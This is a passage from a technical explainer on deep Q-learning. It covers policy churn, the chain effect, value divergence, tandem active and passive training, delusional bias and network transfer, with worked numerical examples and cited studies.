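*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. Under policy 2, the term in brackets at step $t$ equals, on average, $r_t + \gamma V_{\pi_1}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\pi_1}(s_t)$. When these terms are multiplied by $\gamma^t and added over all steps, each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving only policy 2's rewards and policy 1's starting value. The result is usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002),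 but *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites Howard (1960).

Where the two policies choose the same action, the term is zero. Suppose they disagree in 1% of the states that policy 2 visits and each disagreement costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, policy 2's value is lower by

$$\frac{1}{0.01} \times 0.01 \times 5 = 5.$$

If each disagreement lowered the return by 50 instead, the difference would be 50, with the same 99% agreement. Even small losses add up when the agent keeps making mistakes. In the last row of the traffic table, continuing instead of switching lowers the return by about 18 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that made mistakes of this size on a tenth of its steps would lose about 180.

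The lemma can also show when a difference must be an error. Suppose two networks' values for the starting state differ by 50, and their greedy policies disagree in 1% of visited states, with each disagreement reducing the expected return by 5. The true values differ by only 5, so at least 45 of the difference comes from errors in one or both networks.

### Similar values with different actions

Two networks can also assign almost the same values and choose different actions wherever action gaps are small. In the starting square of FrozenLake, the network that Andrews and colleagues trained gives 56.9 for moving left and 56.8 for moving right. A second network that gave 56.8 for left and 56.9 for right would move right instead. The optimal values are 53.6 for left and 52.3 for right, so moving right would lower the true value by 1.3.

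Schaul and colleagues tested the role of action gaps on Atari with *advantage learning*, which lowers the values of actions other than the best one. This widened the gaps and substantially reduced how often an update changed the greedy action. Some Atari games have several buttons with the same effect, but most of the changes were between actions with different effects.

Different actions don't always lower a policy's value, though. Schaul and colleagues define the *null space* of a policy as the set of policies that match its value in every state. They measure its size by its *diameter*, the largest share of states in which two policies from the set can choose different actions. The null space is large when several routes lead to the same place, or when actions often have no effect, as when a character is falling.

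In a three-by-three grid with a reward in the bottom right corner, one agent always goes right until it reaches the edge and then down, and another goes down first and then right. Both take a shortest path from every square, so their true values are identical everywhere. They choose different actions in four of the eight squares outside the goal, which gives this null space a diameter of 50%. The optimal values of the two moves are tied in those four squares, so an error of a thousandth in a network's values is enough to decide which one the agent chooses.

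In the column game, by contrast, going down is the only optimal action in each square, so the optimal policy's null space contains only that policy and has a diameter of zero. The same rate of disagreement can therefore leave the score unchanged in one game and lower it in another. A large null space around the optimal policy would explain how a DQN can keep changing its greedy actions in Pong (policy churn) without losing points.

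## How can one training step change decisions in states it did not use?

A DQN computes all its values with the same weights, so a gradient step on 32 transitions also shifts the values of states that do not appear in them.

### The effect of one step on another state

In plain gradient descent, a step on action $a$ in state $s$, with step size $\alpha$ and error $\delta$, changes the weights by $\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$. To find the effect on some other value, multiply this change by the other value's own gradient:

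$$Q_{\text{new}}(\bar s,\bar a) - Q_{\text{old}}(\bar s,\bar a) \;\approx\; \alpha\,\delta\;\, \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) uses this approximation, which holds for small steps. The product of the two gradients is called the *neural tangent kernel*. It is large when the two values depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when they share no weights, and negative when raising one lowers the other. For a minibatch, the change is the average of 32 such terms.

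In the earlier example from the column game, the error for moving down from square 2 was 0.255 and the step size was 0.1. Suppose that in square 1 the network gives 0.50 for up and 0.51 for down, and that the gradient products with the trained move are 0.8 for up and 0.3 for down. The step raises the value of up by $0.1 \times 0.255 \times 0.8 = 0.020$ and the value of down by 0.008. The network now gives 0.520 for up and 0.518 for down, so the greedy action in square 1 has changed from down to up, although the step used no data from square 1.

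If both products had been 0.8, the step would have raised the value level in square 1 without changing the decision.

### How often greedy actions change

Schaul and colleagues measured this policy churn on 15 Atari games, with three seeds per game. They compared the online network with the target network one update after the algorithm copied the online weights to the target, when the two networks differed by only that update. They ran both networks on the same states from the replay memory and counted how often the greedy actions differed.

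They tested Double DQN and a version of R2D2, a relative of DQN whose network keeps a memory of earlier frames. The two agents have little in common in their settings, but their churn was similar:

| | Double DQN | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 1.7 million | 5.5 million |
| States per update | 32 | 2,560 |
| Copies playing in parallel | 1 | 192 |
| Rewards in each target before bootstrapping | 1 | 5 |
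| Greedy actions changed per update | about 9% | about 6% |

A DQN makes about ten million updates in a full training run, so at this rate the greedy action in an average state changes nearly a million times.

In measurements, it takes about one update to change DQN's greedy action in 10% of states, far fewer than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues informally surveyed more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, and their median estimate was 1,000 updates, with a range from one to a million.

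Many of these changes, however, must reverse earlier ones or recur in the same states. For R2D2, the greedy action usually differed in 20% to 60% of states after 100 updates, not much more than after 20 updates. If each update changed the action in a different 6% of states, 20 updates would be enough to change it in every state. Skiing was an exception. An update there changed the greedy action either in all the sampled states or in none, so the network's values apparently hardly depended on the state.

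Churn was highest early in training. In Pong, it was still about 5% per update after the score had levelled off, but it eventually seemed to decline when Schaul and colleagues turned off random exploration.

### Testing possible causes

Duplicate buttons can't account for most of the churn. In Pong, only up, down and doing nothing matter, so most of the 18 buttons are duplicates, but there was no sign that switches stayed within groups of equivalent buttons. When Schaul and colleagues gave R2D2 three copies of every button, 54 in all, it didn't switch mainly between copies either.

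Changes in the agent's training data are not the main cause of churn, although each new policy does collect different experience. To test this, the researchers trained Double DQN normally on five games for 50 million frames and then fixed the policy that supplied the data. Churn remained high as the network kept learning, even though its actions no longer affected its training data.

The targets were still changing in that experiment because they contained the network's own estimates. In a further test, Schaul and colleagues replaced them with the returns the fixed policy actually obtained. This turned the task into ordinary supervised learning with noisy targets, and churn was about as high as before. Churn can therefore occur without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping might still add to it.

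Small action gaps seem to be part of the cause, as the experiment with advantage learning suggested. Even among agents trained with the same algorithm, larger gaps were associated with less churn. The gradient formula predicts this, because a given shift in values reverses fewer decisions when the gaps are wide.

Freezing most of the network had the largest effect on churn. After 50 million frames, the researchers let only the last few layers keep learning. When only the last layer could learn, which makes the values a linear function of fixed features, churn dropped sharply. It rose again when a second layer could also learn, and more trainable layers generally meant more churn.

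Schaul and colleagues take this as evidence that deep, non-linear learning is the key ingredient in churn. But freezing layers also reduces the number of weights that training can change. In this network, the last layer has fewer than 10,000 weights, while the layer before it has about 1.6 million. The jump in churn between one trainable layer and two could therefore come partly from changing more weights at each step, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of non-linearity.

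### Churn in Catch and in exact methods

To see how much change learning requires, Schaul and colleagues used Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Catch has few enough states to solve exactly with *value iteration*, which applies the Bellman optimality equation to every state until the values stop changing. Value iteration found the optimal policy in ten steps.

Over those ten steps, the total policy change was only 0.09, where 1 would mean that the policy had switched completely once in every state. The total is low partly because the starting policy was random and many states in Catch have several equally good actions. By comparison, a Double DQN on Atari changes its policy by about as much in a single update.

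The researchers then moved from value iteration towards DQN in stages, adding learning from individual moves, then a small network, then a deeper one, and finally replay and minibatches. Of the factors they varied, using a network at all was most closely associated with churn. Network width had a less consistent effect, with wider networks churning more in the version closest to DQN but less in a simpler version of Q-learning.

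Late in training on Catch, most of the remaining changes occurred in states where several actions were equally optimal (the optimal policy's null space). Changes in states where the choice mattered became rarer.

Churn can also occur without a network. Schaul and colleagues describe a slot machine with two arms, where a table of values can churn at every update. Suppose both arms are really worth 10, their estimates start at 0 and 0.05, and the agent updates them in turn with a step size of 0.1. The first update raises the first arm's estimate to 1.00, above the second arm's 0.05. The second update raises the second arm's estimate to 1.045, the third raises the first arm's to 1.90, and so on. The greedy choice changes every time because the most recently updated arm always has the higher estimate.

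### A network that generalizes and a noisy learning signal

Schaul and colleagues propose that DQN's churn requires both a noisy learning process and a non-linear network in which each update can affect every state and action. The noise may come from small minibatches, large step sizes, random returns or changing targets.

This fits the gradient formula, in which the network determines the gradient products and the noise affects the error $\delta$. Suppose a state leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its true value is 5, but even a network that outputs exactly 5 has an error of 5 or −5 on every sample. These errors cancel on average, but each one still changes the weights, which changes the values of other states.

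The evidence for the first part is stronger than for the second, because the researchers varied the network directly, but none of the Atari experiments removed all the noise. Even the experiment that used real returns had random minibatches and variable returns.

A comparison with supervised learning suggests that using a neural network is not enough on its own to cause such frequent changes in decisions. A network learning to recognize handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates. This means between 0.1% and 1% of labels changed per update, far below the 9% of decisions that changed with Double DQN. But recognizing digits is also a different and much easier task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

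### Churn as a form of exploration

An agent that always took the greedy action of a fixed network would see very little of a nearly deterministic game. If the network's greedy actions keep changing, the agent tries different things even without deliberate randomness. Schaul and colleagues tested whether Double DQN benefits from this by removing each source of variety in turn and comparing scores.

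In the first experiment, the agent stopped taking random actions after an initial phase covering 2% of training. In many games, it still learned well. In the second, the agent took random actions again but chose its other actions with the target network, whose weights stay the same for 120,000 frames. The learning network's choices still changed often, but most of those changes no longer affected the agent's behaviour, and scores were sometimes lower. With neither random actions nor frequent policy changes, scores often collapsed completely.

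This is good evidence that churn can help an agent explore, but it doesn't show that the agent needs so much churn. In a further test, the agent chose its actions using a separate copy of the network. Refreshing this copy only once every 1,000 updates or so preserved most of the benefit, although some games gained from more frequent refreshes. Advantage learning also did well without random actions, despite its lower churn.

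Churn was a less reliable substitute for random actions in R2D2 than in Double DQN. Without random actions, R2D2 seemed to perform worse in about half of the games. Schaul and colleagues point out that R2D2 had no initial phase of heavy random exploration. It also made only about 40,000 updates, so it played with far fewer distinct policies than Double DQN.

### The chain effect

Each update changes values and actions in states outside its minibatch. Tang and Berseth argue that these changes also distort later updates. They call the change in a value network's outputs for those states *value churn*, and the corresponding change in the policy's actions *policy churn*.

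The argument is easiest to follow for actor-critic methods, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. Updating the critic also changes its values in states the update did not use, which changes how the actor's next update adjusts its actions. That update also changes the actor's actions in other states, and the critic's next targets use the values of those new actions. Each network therefore learns from changes in the other that were not based on experience in the states where they occurred. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the *chain effect*.

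DQN has no actor, but its greedy actions play a similar role. In the column game, the unrelated update raised the highest value in square 1 from 0.510 to 0.520. Once the algorithm copies the new weights to the target network, the target for moving up from square 2 to square 1 rises from 0.459 to 0.468. The agent also now goes up in square 1 and leaves without a reward, and learning from that move will lower the value of going up. The feedback can therefore correct an error as well as spread it.

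Tang and Berseth measured this effect by training Double DQN with six seeds on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They compared each network's Q-values in randomly sampled states with those of its versions from up to 20 updates earlier. The differences grew with the number of updates between versions, and the share of states with a different greedy action rose above 20%. The highest Q-value in each state also fell on average.

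These measurements show that the changes accumulate, but they don't prove that the changes amplify each other, because two versions of a network will generally drift apart over 20 updates even without feedback. The mathematical derivation shows where earlier churn enters the next update, but not whether the resulting errors grow or cancel out. Tang and Berseth leave a full theoretical analysis to future work.

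Adding a penalty for changing values outside the minibatch reduced churn and raised Double DQN's scores, most clearly on Asterix and Seaquest. This supports the idea that churn can harm learning, but it is weaker evidence for the chain effect. IQL learns from a fixed dataset and trains its value networks without using its policy, so policy churn cannot feed back into its values. Reducing policy churn with the penalty still raised IQL's score on five of six maze tasks.

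### Why other researchers found weak interference

These results seem at first to conflict with *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022), which found that DQNs often learn to treat states almost independently, much as a lookup table does. The paper uses *interference* to mean the effect that an update for one transition has on the predicted values of other states.

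A network with no interference at all could not generalize, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word more narrowly, to mean an update that damages what the agent has already learned.

Lyle and colleagues sampled transitions from the replay memory, made a separate trial update for each one, and recorded how it changed the value of every state in the sample. They measured these changes instead of estimating them by multiplying gradients, because common optimizers adjust the step size for each weight and carry over momentum from earlier steps. The result was a matrix with one row per update and one column per state.

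For a table, only the diagonal of this matrix contains changes, and its rank (the number of independent patterns among its rows) is the highest possible. If a single weight determined all the values, every update would produce a multiple of the same pattern, so the rank would be 1. Lyle and colleagues counted only patterns at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one and called the result the *update rank*.

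On Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQNs started low and rose substantially within about five million frames. Without rewards, it stayed low. In a separate set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic network trained only on bootstrapped targets had a higher update rank early in training than the networks that chose actions.

Their explanation is that bootstrapping corrects some errors much faster than others. For a table of values under a fixed policy with a discount factor of 0.99, an error shared by all states shrinks at a rate of only 0.01, as with the value level discussed earlier. An error that changes sign at every step shrinks at a rate of $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$, which is 199 times as fast. Early in training, the network therefore has to fit sharp differences between successive states before it has learned the overall shape of the value function. Lyle and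 colleagues argue that this discourages it from generalizing between those states.

None of this rules out high churn, because update rank describes the pattern of the changes, not their size. Suppose updating either of two states changes its own value by 1 and the other state's value by 0.3. The two patterns of change have strengths of 1.3 and 0.7. Both count toward the update rank, which is therefore 2, the same as for a table. But the change of 0.3 can easily reverse the decision in the other state if the action gap there is small.

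Lyle and colleagues also tracked only the highest value in each state. If two actions go from 4.80 and 4.79 to 4.80 and 4.81, the highest value rises by only 0.01, but the greedy action changes. They found similar trends when they summarized the action values in other ways, but none of these summaries measures changes in the greedy action. Their trial updates also used one transition each, whereas Double DQN's churn reflects the combined effect of 32 transitions.

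The two findings are therefore compatible. Churn was highest early in training, when the update rank was lowest and updates were least specific to individual states. This timing could be a coincidence, because the studies used different networks and measures. Measuring churn and update rank in the same saved networks would show whether they are related.

### Newer work on churn

More recent research connects churn to a loss of *plasticity*, an agent's ability to keep learning when its task changes. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn got worse as plasticity declined, which they attribute to a gradual fall in the rank of the matrix of gradient products. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also links plasticity loss to worsening churn and falling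 rank, and tries to prevent it by redesigning the network's layers.

A falling rank means that updates for different states increasingly change the values in the same few directions, so it makes sense that churn would rise. Lyle and colleagues saw rank rise during training, but their DQNs played a single game, while these agents faced a series of changing tasks.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) measures the difference between successive policies to track how quickly the learning problem is changing. It does not try to explain or reduce that difference.

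### From one run to two

Churn could make tiny differences between runs grow. Two runs that differ only in rounding will eventually choose different actions in a state with a small action gap. From then on their experience differs, and each update from it changes decisions in many other states. This would help explain the cascading effect that Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone described. But this account is an inference, because all the churn measurements above compare a network with an earlier version of itself, and Tanaka and Mahmood compared only the scores of their runs.

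*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) studies networks in the limit of infinite width, where the gradient products stay constant throughout training. Even in this limit, the choice and order of minibatches affect the network's values after a limited training period, so two runs that draw different minibatches can end with different values even if their gradient products are identical. Real DQNs differ from this limit because they have finite width and their gradient products change during training. The paper's experiments use only a small deterministic grid.

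More churn doesn't necessarily mean a worse run. On the Atari game Freeway, one of Schaul and colleagues' three Double DQN seeds learned to play well, while the other two collapsed to a score of zero and had much lower churn. A direct test of how churn affects differences between runs would train many seeds at several levels of churn and compare their Q-values and greedy actions in the same states. It would also need to compare each run with itself a few updates later, since two seeds that choose different greedy actions in 5% of states may differ no more than one Pong agent does from one update to the next.

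## Why are errors not always corrected by further training?

More training usually reduces a network's errors, but it may not correct a DQN's, because those errors affect the training through two feedback loops. In the *target loop*, the DQN uses its own value estimates to compute its training targets. In the *data loop*, it uses these estimates to choose actions, which determine whether it collects the data that could correct them.

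Both loops can remove errors. An agent that overrates an action will take it, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. But either loop can also preserve an error or make it larger.

### Two states with diverging values

The target loop can amplify errors when a method combines function approximation (many states share the same weights), bootstrapping, and *off-policy* learning (learning about one policy from data that another policy collected). Sutton and Barto call this combination the *deadly triad*. DQN has all three. Its learning is off-policy because its targets assume greedy play, while its replay memory holds moves by older versions of the agent, some of them random.

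Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a version with a discount factor of 0.99. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. A single weight $w$ determines both estimated values, which are $w$ for state 1 and $2w$ for state 2. The true values are both 0, so $w = 0$ gives them exactly.

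Suppose $w$ starts at 1 and training uses only the move from state 1. The target is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, so the error is 0.98, and a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.098. This also raises the value of state 2 to 2.196, so the next target is 2.17. After 100 updates, $w$ is above 11,000. A table of values wouldn't have this problem, because raising the value of state 1 wouldn't change the value of state 2 or the target.

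Updates in state 2 lower $w$, but only slightly, because the target there is $1.98w$ and the current value is $2w$. It takes about 25 of them to cancel one update in state 1. An agent learning from its own experience would easily get that many, since it stays in state 2 forever. But if training samples the two states equally often, the values diverge.

A target network only slows this down. With equal sampling, fitting the frozen targets as well as possible before each copy would still multiply $w$ by 1.188 each time. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves that Q-learning with fixed features converges if the copies are far enough apart and the step size is suitable. The proof also requires a condition on the repeated fitting itself, which the two-state example doesn't meet.

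Learning from the agent's own actions gives some protection against divergence. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves this for Q-learning with fixed features and an agent that acts almost greedily, with action probabilities that change smoothly with the weights. Under these conditions, the weights approach a bounded region at a known rate. The paper's theorem does not establish that the weights settle on one set of values within that region, as the values in tabular Q-learning would.

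### How often values diverge on Atari

To see how serious the problem is for deep networks, van Hasselt and colleagues trained each of 336 DQN variants three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of over 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. Learned values often rose far above 100, the largest possible true value, before falling back, but they did not grow without limit in any run.

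The two-state example can behave the same way. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave it a second adjustable weight, its values rose sharply and then converged to 0.

The 61% of runs that exceeded 100 with plain Q-learning targets (no target network and no correction for overestimation) is an average. The share depended on three other settings:

| Setting | Runs above 100, plain Q-learning |
|---|---|
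| Rewards in each target before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | 94% → 21% |
| Network size, from small to larger | 53% → 67% |
| Preference for replaying transitions with large errors, from none to strong | 52% → 77% |

Double DQN's targets lowered the share to about 10%. The share was 33% with a variant that corrected for overestimation but took the values from the network being trained, so both the correction and the separate network helped. The result for network size surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less.

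Variants with impossible values usually scored worse. But some plain Q-learning variants played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the ranking of the actions was still roughly right. The largest networks had some of the best scores even though, with plain Q-learning, they also had the most impossible values. Even where high values and low scores occur together, the values may not be the cause, because a setting such as ten-reward targets can also improve learning in other ways.

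A limit of 100 also misses many errors, since the values an agent can achieve are usually much smaller. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way such errors could arise. When an action earns a reward, the update also raises that action's value in the next, similar-looking state. The maximum in the target then tends to pick the same action again, which raises its value further. If this continued, the value would approach $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so the inflated estimate would never exceed the limit.

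The evidence offered for the proposed loop is that, on the game Alien, the best next action in the targets matched the action just taken far more often than by chance. This is weak support because moving in the same direction for several steps is often sensible in a maze game, and the count included transitions without a reward, which the explanation excludes.

The target loop can make runs with different seeds end very differently. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained 64 runs of SAC, an actor-critic method, on a simulated walking task with identical settings. They stopped any run whose critic's loss or values exploded, which happened to 31 of them within 80,000 steps. Among pairs of runs that could be ranked, the one whose values grew faster between steps 5,000 and 15,000 failed first about 78% of the time.

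This was a stress test, with very wide networks, no normalization and four updates per step of play. The values of smaller, standard networks stayed bounded in a shorter test, even with 16 updates per step. The experiment shows that small early differences in growth can lead to different results across seeds, but ordinary DQN training may rarely reach such conditions.

### Two networks, one stream of data

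In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) stopped a network from influencing its own training data while leaving the rest of training almost unchanged. They trained two Double DQN networks side by side, which initially differed only in their random weights. The *active* network played the game and filled the replay memory. The *passive* network trained on the same minibatches in the same order, but it chose actions only in tests, which added no training data.

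They called this arrangement *tandem* learning, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game. The passive agents generally scored much worse than the active ones, although both trained on exactly the same experience.

After 100 million steps, the two networks chose different greedy actions in more than 75% of the states in the replay memory, on average across the games. For comparison, two agents choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time with four available actions and 94% of the time with 18. The two networks' values were similar for the actions the active agent normally took, but less closely related for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation got worse as training continued.

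Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive network's uncorrected errors to actions that the active agent rarely takes. An agent that explores on 1% of its steps and has 18 buttons takes any particular non-greedy action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. Suppose that going right is worth 5 and going left is worth 3, but the passive network estimates them at 5 and 6. In a test, it goes left. If it were collecting its own data, training would soon lower its estimate for left towards 3. But the active agent keeps going right, so the passive network gets almost no data about going left.

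### Ruling out other explanations

Bootstrapping from its own bad estimates made the passive network's values worse, but it was not the main reason the network played poorly. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by giving the passive network the active network's targets, so that both trained on identical states, actions and targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly. Of the four games they used for most of these tests, it still learned effectively only in the easiest, such as Pong.

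Extra training updates on the same data made the passive agent worse. A larger replay memory, with older and more varied experience, helped somewhat but mostly delayed the decline. The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent explored more, but randomness in the game itself (sticky actions) made little difference. This fits the explanation, because the network can't learn from sticky actions what happens when the agent deliberately chooses something else.

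Ostrovski and colleagues copied a network that already played well, froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy's score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Because the copy started with the same weights as the original, a bad starting point can't explain the decline. Training on a frozen replay memory instead caused a slower but similar collapse.

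Without bootstrapping, the copy learned to predict the returns that the frozen policy actually obtained. Its predictions became accurate for its training data, but its play still collapsed. As in the cart-pole experiments of Wissmann and colleagues, good targets weren't enough to produce a good policy.

In another test, the passive network learned to match all of the active network's action values, including those for actions the agent rarely took. The gap in scores between the two networks then shrank greatly, and in some games it disappeared. It also largely disappeared when the passive network shared the active network's lower layers and trained only its last one. This suggests that the flexibility of deep networks contributes to the problem, though training only one layer also leaves far fewer weights that can be learned incorrectly.

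Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive network play, and mixed its own transitions into its training data. When these made up 10% to 20% of the data, the gap shrank substantially, and when they made up half, it vanished.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, a method that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy in simulated play. Agents that trained only on another agent's data usually scored worse, and in tandem training, tiny differences in initial weights were enough to cause this. Letting the agents collect about 10% of their training data themselves largely restored their scores. When the researchers added self-collected data only if the agent was entering unfamiliar situations, an average of about 6% was enough. DreamerV3 isn't derived from DQN, so the need for self-collected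 data doesn't seem to be specific to Q-learning.

### What this means for differences between runs

A tandem pair is, in effect, two seeds of the same algorithm trained on the same experience. Its result means that the data one run collects can correct that run's network but leave another network's errors in place. In ordinary training, each run tests the actions that its own estimates favour. Two successful runs can therefore have accurate values for the actions they usually take but disagree about other actions, and there is little in either run's data to reduce the disagreement.

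The 75% disagreement can't be used as an estimate of the disagreement between two ordinary runs, though. The passive agents usually played much worse than the active ones, which could make the figure too high. But two ordinary runs also train on different data, while the tandem networks trained on the same data, which could make it too low.

The data loop can lead runs to different outcomes even when they start from identical weights. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, trained a linear version of DQN, with replay and a target network, on a game with two states and two actions. The model's features could represent the optimal values exactly, and its starting policy was nearly optimal. Of three runs, one ended with the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies.

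One explanation divides the possible weights into regions, each with its own greedy policy. Within a region, the agent collects one kind of data, which pulls the weights towards one point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can stay there, even if the policy is bad. If it lies outside, the weights cross into another region, where the data and the direction of the pull suddenly change. When the pull on each side of a border is towards the other side, the agent can keep switching policies. Random differences early in training can determine which region a run ends up in.

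Their proof covers a simplified algorithm without replay or a target network. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) gives an even smaller example, with one state and two actions. With enough exploration, a solution with the optimal policy exists, but Q-learning can't converge to it.

### Which loop matters more for DQN?

For Double DQN on Atari, I think the evidence points more strongly to the data loop than to the target loop. Correcting the passive network's targets barely improved its play, but training it partly on its own data improved it a lot. Values above the possible maximum were also fairly rare with Double DQN's targets. The target loop is probably a much bigger problem for plain Q-learning without a target network, which the tandem experiments didn't test.

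The tandem results show that agents need the data loop, but not that the loop causes their errors. The loop usually helps when an agent acts for itself. It fails mainly for actions the agent undervalues, because the agent avoids them and relies on random exploration to discover the mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues add that when action gaps are small, even errors that average to zero can change which data the agent collects.

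Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. That seems too broad. They acknowledge that earlier researchers got strong results by training on all 200 million transitions from a full run, and suggest that the much larger dataset explains the difference. Their own experiments used datasets at most modestly larger than the usual one million transitions.

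### Targets that assume an impossible policy

Some errors would remain even if the agent explored everything and training error were minimized perfectly. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes one source, called *delusional bias*. Each target is computed as if the agent will take the best action in the next state, but the network may be unable to represent a single policy that takes all of those actions.

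Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. "Continue" leads to the next state, and continuing from state 4 earns 2 and ends the game. "Stop" ends the game without reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of leading to state 4. Two weights determine all the values:

| State | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\theta_2$ | $0.8\,\theta_1$ |
| 2 | 0 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ |
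| 3 | 0 | $-\theta_1$ |
| 4 | $\theta_2$ | $-\theta_1$ |

Always continuing would earn 2, but no weights produce that policy, because continuing in state 2 requires a positive $\theta_1$ and continuing in state 3 requires a negative one. Under the best available policy, the agent stops in state 1 and continues if it lands in state 4, for an expected return of $0.3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The weights $\theta_1 = -2$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$ give this policy.

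Q-learning moves away from these weights. With them, the value of continuing in state 3 is 2, so the target for continuing in state 2 is also 2, while the current value is −1.6. Raising that value means raising $\theta_1$, which lowers the value of continuing in states 3 and 4, even though the target depends on continuing in state 3.

With an exploration rate of 50%, training settles near $\theta_1 = -0.235$ and $\theta_2 = 0.279$. The agent now prefers to stop in state 4 as well, and its expected return is only 0.3. More data or longer training would not improve this result. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the best available policy in this example if it leaves out the conflicting updates.

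### Accurate values that lead to a worse policy

Delusional bias comes from the targets, but a similar conflict can arise without bootstrapping. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, consider an agent that alternates between fitting values to the states its current policy visits and switching to the policy that looks best according to those values. This causes problems because the second step also relies on the values of states the current policy never visits.

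In one of their examples, the agent chooses once between two paths. The left path leads through states B and D and the right path through C and E. The choice itself earns nothing, and the rewards on leaving each state are:

| Path | First state | Second state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | B: +1 | D: −1 | 0 |
| Right | C: −1 | E: +3 | 2 |

The approximation has to give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value. Suppose the agent goes right. It learns the exact values of the states it visits, 2 for C and 3 for E. But B now also has a value of 3, so left looks better than right and the agent switches. On the left path it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C now also has a value of −1, so left still looks better and the agent never goes back. It ends up with the worse policy even though its values were exact for every state it visited.

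If the two rewards on the right path are swapped, the outcome depends on the agent's starting values. An agent that goes right learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth −1, so it also values B at −1 and keeps going right. An agent that goes left still values C at −1 and keeps going left. When Young and Sutton ran Q-learning 30 times on this version from random starting values, the runs split between these two outcomes.

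They also trained small DQNs on versions of these games. On the game that favours the worse path, networks with two hidden units usually ended up with higher values for it, and in 7 of 30 runs the two actions' values stayed so close that the policy kept switching. On the game with two stable outcomes, many of these networks first approached the worse one, but all eventually found the better policy. Networks with four hidden units learned to play well in every game, though sometimes very slowly.

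A larger network can therefore remove this conflict, at least in small games. Schaul and colleagues doubt that cycles of this kind explain policy churn on Atari, because their networks should be able to approximate any value function reasonably well. Young and Sutton anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that training never fits the values perfectly in practice, so a large network's estimates for rarely visited states can still affect the policy. In the tandem experiments, the passive networks had the same capacity as the active ones, but their estimates for rare actions were still bad enough to make them play badly.

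## Can learned values be reused in a changed environment?

Training a DQN takes millions of steps, so it would be useful to keep the network when the environment changes. There are four ways to reuse it, and each depends on a different property of the old network:

| Kind of reuse | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Running the old network unchanged (*zero-shot transfer*) | The order of the actions in the states the agent reaches |
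| Training the old network further (*fine-tuning*) | The starting point, which must be quicker to correct than a random one |
| Keeping the inner layers and learning a new last layer | The features that the inner layers compute; the old values don't matter |
| Using the values as a judge of outcomes or a stand-in for an objective | The value level, and the differences between states |

In the slippery column game, the old network still plays perfectly, so its play would need little fine-tuning. But suppose a designer uses the network's values to decide whether to start a game, and requires an expected return of at least 0.75. The old value for square 1 is 0.81, so the designer would start the game even though the true value is now about 0.69.

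Networks that get no further training often play modified Atari games badly, as the frozen tests showed. Most research on reuse therefore lets the network keep learning.

### From one Atari game to another

Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, trained networks on one Atari game and then continued training them on another, for every pair in a set of ten games. They used Double DQN and DQV, a method related to DQN that also learns a separate value for each state. They used slightly different sets of games for the two methods.

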